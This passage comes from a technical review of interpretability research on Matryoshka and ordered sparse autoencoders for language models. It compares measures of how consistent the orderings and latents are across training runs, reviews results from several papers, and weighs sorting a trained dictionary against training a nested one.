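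The trends in the Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma were broadly the same as in other kinds, which the paper takes as evidence that absorption is not the main cause. It also suggests that nesting does not make the whole set of active latents much more stable.

An overall rate does not show which latents switched off. If the order runs from general to specific, most of the losses should be in the later blocks. But in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, those blocks contain only ten of the 32 active latents. If the dictionaries in the adjective test have a similar split, any loss above about 31% must include latents from the first block. Some of these could represent frequent but specific features, so it would help to count the losses in each block separately.

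#### A test that would separate the two

None of these results separates generality from frequency. Success on *SynthSAEBench* doesn't either, because the most general features in its synthetic data are also the most frequent. Checking whether parents come before their children in a trained dictionary would have the same problem, since a parent feature is always at least as frequent as its child.

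A better test would compare latents from different blocks that fire equally often and equally strongly, and count how many different words activate each. If latents from earlier blocks still responded to more words, the order would reflect generality as well as error reduction. The earlier calculation for perpendicular decoder directions gives no reason to expect that result.

### Whether different runs produce the same order

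Two training runs could both put frequent latents first and still disagree about which latents those are. To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other so that the total similarity of their decoder directions is as high as possible. The average cosine similarity of the pairs is called stability. Orderedness is the rank correlation between the positions of the paired latents:

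$$\text{orderedness} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{j=1}^{m} (j - \mu(j))^2}{m(m^2 - 1)},$$

where $\mu(j)$ is the position of latent $j$'s partner and $m$ is the dictionary width. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A poor match counts as much as a close one, so orderedness is hard to interpret when stability is low.

With fixed prefixes, a dictionary normally can't reach 1. Suppose two runs put exactly the same latents in each block but in random order within it. If block $i$ contains a share $a_i$ of the dictionary, the expected orderedness is about

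$$1 - \sum_i a_i^3 .$$

For the standard five-level design this is 0.83. A lower value means that the runs also disagree about which latents belong in which block.

#### Synthetic data

Wang and colleagues first tested their every-prefix design, the ordered sparse autoencoder, on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five features active on each input. Some features were much more frequent than others, but all had the same distribution of strengths, so the most frequent features also tended to reduce the error most.

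The table gives averages over ten seeds. Orderedness here compares each trained dictionary with the true features sorted by frequency.

| Design | Stability between runs | Similarity to true features | Orderedness | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
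| Every prefix | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.673 for the orderedness of fixed prefixes. This is probably a misprint for 0.0673, since the other designs have standard deviations of about 0.08 to 0.13.

Using every prefix clearly produced the best order, but the experiment also used unit sweeping, a technique from nested dropout that freezes latents one by one, starting with the first. Freezing also encourages an order, so the 0.73 reflects both the loss and the training schedule. Fixed and random prefixes scored low partly because their latents failed to learn the features. Their average similarity to the true features was only about 0.5, so many latents had no close match with which to make a meaningful comparison of position.

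In the first three designs, the runs resemble one another more than they resemble the truth, so they must share some mistakes. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that a dictionary is correct.

Wang and colleagues were surprised that the most constrained design had the lowest error, and ran a second test with 32 features in 16 dimensions. When the features were about equally frequent, the ordered design reached an orderedness of only about 0.5. Its similarity to the true features was about 0.9, the same as for the TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, but its reconstruction error was higher than TopK's. The second result is probably more realistic, because the hedging calculation implies that training on short prefixes should make reconstruction somewhat worse.

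#### Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M

Language models have no true order to compare with, so Wang and colleagues compared runs with each other. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active latents and nine seeds per design. They did not use unit sweeping, and they took the weights for the ordered design from the same piecewise distribution as for the Matryoshka baselines, which makes this experiment a better test of using every prefix than the synthetic one. The ordered design reconstructed slightly less well, so they compared checkpoints with similar errors.

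Orderedness approached 0.8 for the ordered design, higher than for either fixed or random prefixes. With fixed prefixes, it was close to zero among the first 128 latents, which form the first block. This confirms that there is no reproducible order inside a block. Orderedness then rose to about 0.5, well below the 0.83 that perfect agreement about blocks would give if the other blocks had the standard proportions. Fixed prefixes therefore reproduce the division into blocks only in part.

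The ordered design was less successful at finding the same latents in each run. Its early latents were very stable, but stability fell sharply later in the dictionary. As the measured prefix grew, its stability dropped below that of random prefixes somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, both Matryoshka designs were more stable than the ordered one.

The results for Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, were similar. The ordered design had the highest orderedness beyond the first 128 latents, but it was more stable than random prefixes only up to about that point. Fixed prefixes had higher stability but lower orderedness. When one dictionary was trained on the Pile and the other on Dolma, a different text collection, stability and orderedness both fell by about 0.1 to 0.2.

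Starting both runs from the same random weights raised the ordered design's orderedness to nearly 1.0 and its stability to 0.8, even with different training texts. These high scores are weak evidence of reproducible training, because two untrained dictionaries with the same starting weights would score exactly 1 on both measures. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late latents barely changed during training. Comparisons of each trained dictionary with its own starting state support this, since orderedness over the full dictionary hardly fell for the ordered design but fell substantially for random prefixes. The runs with different seeds are therefore better evidence of reproducibility.

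Undertrained late latents may also affect another of the paper's results. Wang and colleagues inserted latents from dictionaries of 65,536 latents into dictionaries of 4,096, and counted a latent as novel if it improved the reconstruction. The share of novel latents was 74% for ordinary BatchTopK, 53% for random prefixes and 34% for the ordered design. They interpret this as a sign that the small ordered dictionary misses less. But with random prefixes, 36% of the inserted latents had no effect on the error. Of the rest, 82% were novel, slightly more than the 78% for BatchTopK. In the ordered design, most inserted latents made the reconstruction worse. That could mean they duplicated existing latents, as Wang and colleagues assume, but a latent that training had barely changed would probably also make the reconstruction worse.

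### Other evidence on consistency between runs

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of whether runs find the same latents, regardless of position. It covers Matryoshka dictionaries, five other kinds of sparse autoencoder and a new method it introduces, trained on two language models and two image models with three seeds each. The new method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best activations on every input. It reached an average similarity of 0.84 between matched decoder directions and a correlation of 0.78 between matched latents' activations. The reported gains imply averages of about 0.71 and 0.57 for the six existing designs.

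For the image-and-text model CLIP, Choi and colleagues also grouped the decoder directions of one run into clusters and checked whether other runs assigned a similar number of latents to each cluster. The rank correlation of cluster sizes was 0.22 for Matryoshka dictionaries, compared with 0.95 for the new method. So Matryoshka runs can differ even in how they divide their latents among broad groups of concepts, though this result comes from one model at one width and L0.

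Choi and colleagues found that, on synthetic data, consistency between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions across many settings and methods. This is compatible with the shared mistakes in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because Choi and colleagues' settings ranged from easy to very hard, and consistency and recovery naturally both fall as the setting gets harder.

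A small group of early latents may be more durable than the rest. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every run. They started from a trained Matryoshka dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B and, from its shortest prefix, chose the latents that mattered most to the model's next-token predictions. They copied the encoder directions of these latents into a new dictionary, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. After training, they chose again from the copied latents and those in the new shortest prefix.

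After seven such cycles, 197 latents had been chosen in both of the last two. This shows that their directions stayed useful when the rest of the dictionary changed, but not that each run found them independently, because the frozen directions were already present when each new run began. In a control run with frozen random directions, training drove the activity of those latents toward zero, whereas the 197 remained in use.

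The selection was also sensitive to L0, the number of active latents. Martin-Linares and Ling used an L0 of 320 in their main experiment because few latents carried over from one cycle to the next when L0 was between 20 and 80. Most of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries in other work have an L0 in that lower range.

### Sorting instead of nesting

Sorting an ordinary dictionary after training can put its most frequent latents first. This takes very little compute and doesn't change the dictionary's reconstructions, so frequency ordering alone is not a reason to train a nested dictionary.

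Sorting can also be part of nested training. Gradient descent can change what a latent represents but not its position, so a general latent that begins to form late in the dictionary can't move directly to an earlier position. Nabeshima's first version allowed such moves by re-sorting the latents at every batch.

Nabeshima later lost confidence in re-sorting the latents. On the language model, training without it gave slightly better reconstruction at a given L0, and the latents looked reasonable. Nabeshima vaguely recalled that re-sorting had made early latents match small dictionaries less well and middle latents match them better, and after a quick look slightly preferred the re-sorted latents. Bussmann and colleagues did not re-sort, and their dictionary still had clear steps in firing rate, so that kind of order does not require re-sorting.

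Peter and Søgaard compared nested training with sorting an ordinary TopK dictionary and keeping only its first latents. Sorting by average squared activation gave better reconstructions at every size than sorting by firing rate. This fits the calculation that a latent's contribution depends on how strongly it fires as well as how often.

Peter and Søgaard found that, for dictionaries that started with 65,536 latents, nested training did better than sorting at every size they kept. It had lower reconstruction error, preserved the language model's predictions better, and kept the distances between activations closer to the original ones. Sorting the nested dictionary improved it further, as one would expect if the latents inside each block are in no useful order. Peter and Søgaard thought the gain from sorting would be much smaller with more levels.

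The dictionary's starting size also mattered. When cut to 16,384 latents, the nested and sorted dictionaries that started with 65,536 both did better than an ordinary dictionary trained at 16,384, but a sorted dictionary that started with 32,768 did better still. Peter and Søgaard attribute the advantage of the smaller starting size to splitting, which spreads a concept over more latents in a wider dictionary and makes each of them less important.

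By contrast, Bussmann and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries trained at each size explained more variance than prefixes of the same size. It is unclear why the results differ. Peter and Søgaard used a different layer, three levels instead of five, and a tenth as many training tokens.

Peter and Søgaard conclude that sorted ordinary dictionaries are more interpretable than nested ones. They scored the full ordinary dictionary, reasoning that sorting does not change the latents. Each latent does stay the same, but the average score may change when only the most active ones are kept. A fairer comparison would score the 16,384 most active latents of the ordinary dictionary against the innermost 16,384 of the nested one, which are its most interpretable.

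Sorting the latents also cannot repair absorption. If the "female" latent does not fire on "Lily", moving it to the front does not make it fire, and removing the later "Lily" latent leaves nothing to represent the word.
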